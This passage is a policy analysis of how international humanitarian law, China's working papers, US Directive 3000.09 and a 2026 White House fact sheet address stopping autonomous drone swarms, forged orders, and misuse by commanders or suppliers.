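China's position addresses the override more directly. In working papers from 2018 and 2022, it listed "impossibility of termination" as one of five characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, meaning that people cannot stop it once it has started. The other four are lethality, the absence of human control throughout the task, indiscriminate effects, and a capacity to evolve beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing an army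 would want. A weapon with a working stop button would be exempt, even if any jammer could defeat the button.

The 2022 paper also describes acceptable weapons, which people must be able to suspend at any time. A swarm that keeps operating under jamming fails this test but may not meet all five criteria for an unacceptable weapon, so it may fall into neither category. At the September meeting, China welcomed the experts' report and called for a mandate that every state could accept, but did not clarify how it would classify such a swarm.

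### Which rules cover forged orders and misuse

Few of these rules deal directly with who sends an order.

| Rule | Orders forged by an enemy | Misuse by the operator's own side |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Weak authentication may be a failure to take feasible precautions | Forbids the unlawful attack but requires no lock against it |
| Article 36 | A review can examine forgery as part of expected use in war | A review need not foresee every misuse |
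| Directive 3000.09 | Requires protection against interference by unauthorised parties | Does little against a commander who has authority |
| Draft clause on a responsible chain of command | Excludes an enemy | Doesn't restrain the person at the top |
| Draft clause that only humans may change the mission | An enemy officer is also human | So is a corrupt commander |

The directive offers the clearest protection against forged orders. It requires designers to provide stronger safeguards where an unauthorised party could cause more harm, which fits the argument that an order to redirect the swarm needs closer guarding than an order to stop it. Under the law of war, an enemy who forges an order to attack a bus has directed an attack at civilians and is responsible for it. The army that built the swarm may share responsibility if its drones accepted orders without authenticating them.

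American policy addresses misuse by suppliers. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), departments must ensure that no entity can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that troops depend on. This would cover a software company with a secret off switch, but possibly not a satellite service that only carries the orders. The rule also prevents a supplier from interrupting an unlawful attack, unless the government that ordered the attack approves.

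The same memorandum directs the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command". That requirement helps against a rogue officer, but a system that fully respects the chain of command would also obey a leader at the top who turns the swarm on political opponents.

Humanitarian law covers armed conflict, so it may not apply when a leader sends a swarm to a protest in peacetime. Human rights law and the country's own laws still apply. The ICRC warns that weapons built to target people could end up being used in policing, where international law permits force only when absolutely necessary. Human Rights Watch asked for references to human rights law in the experts' text, but was willing to leave them to later negotiations.

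An army could follow all of these rules and still have one person issue all of a swarm's orders, with every order signed, authenticated and logged. The rules don't require a second person to approve an order that lifts the swarm's limits. They also don't protect a junior officer's power to stop the swarm over a superior's objection, or settle whether anyone outside the army should hold a key.
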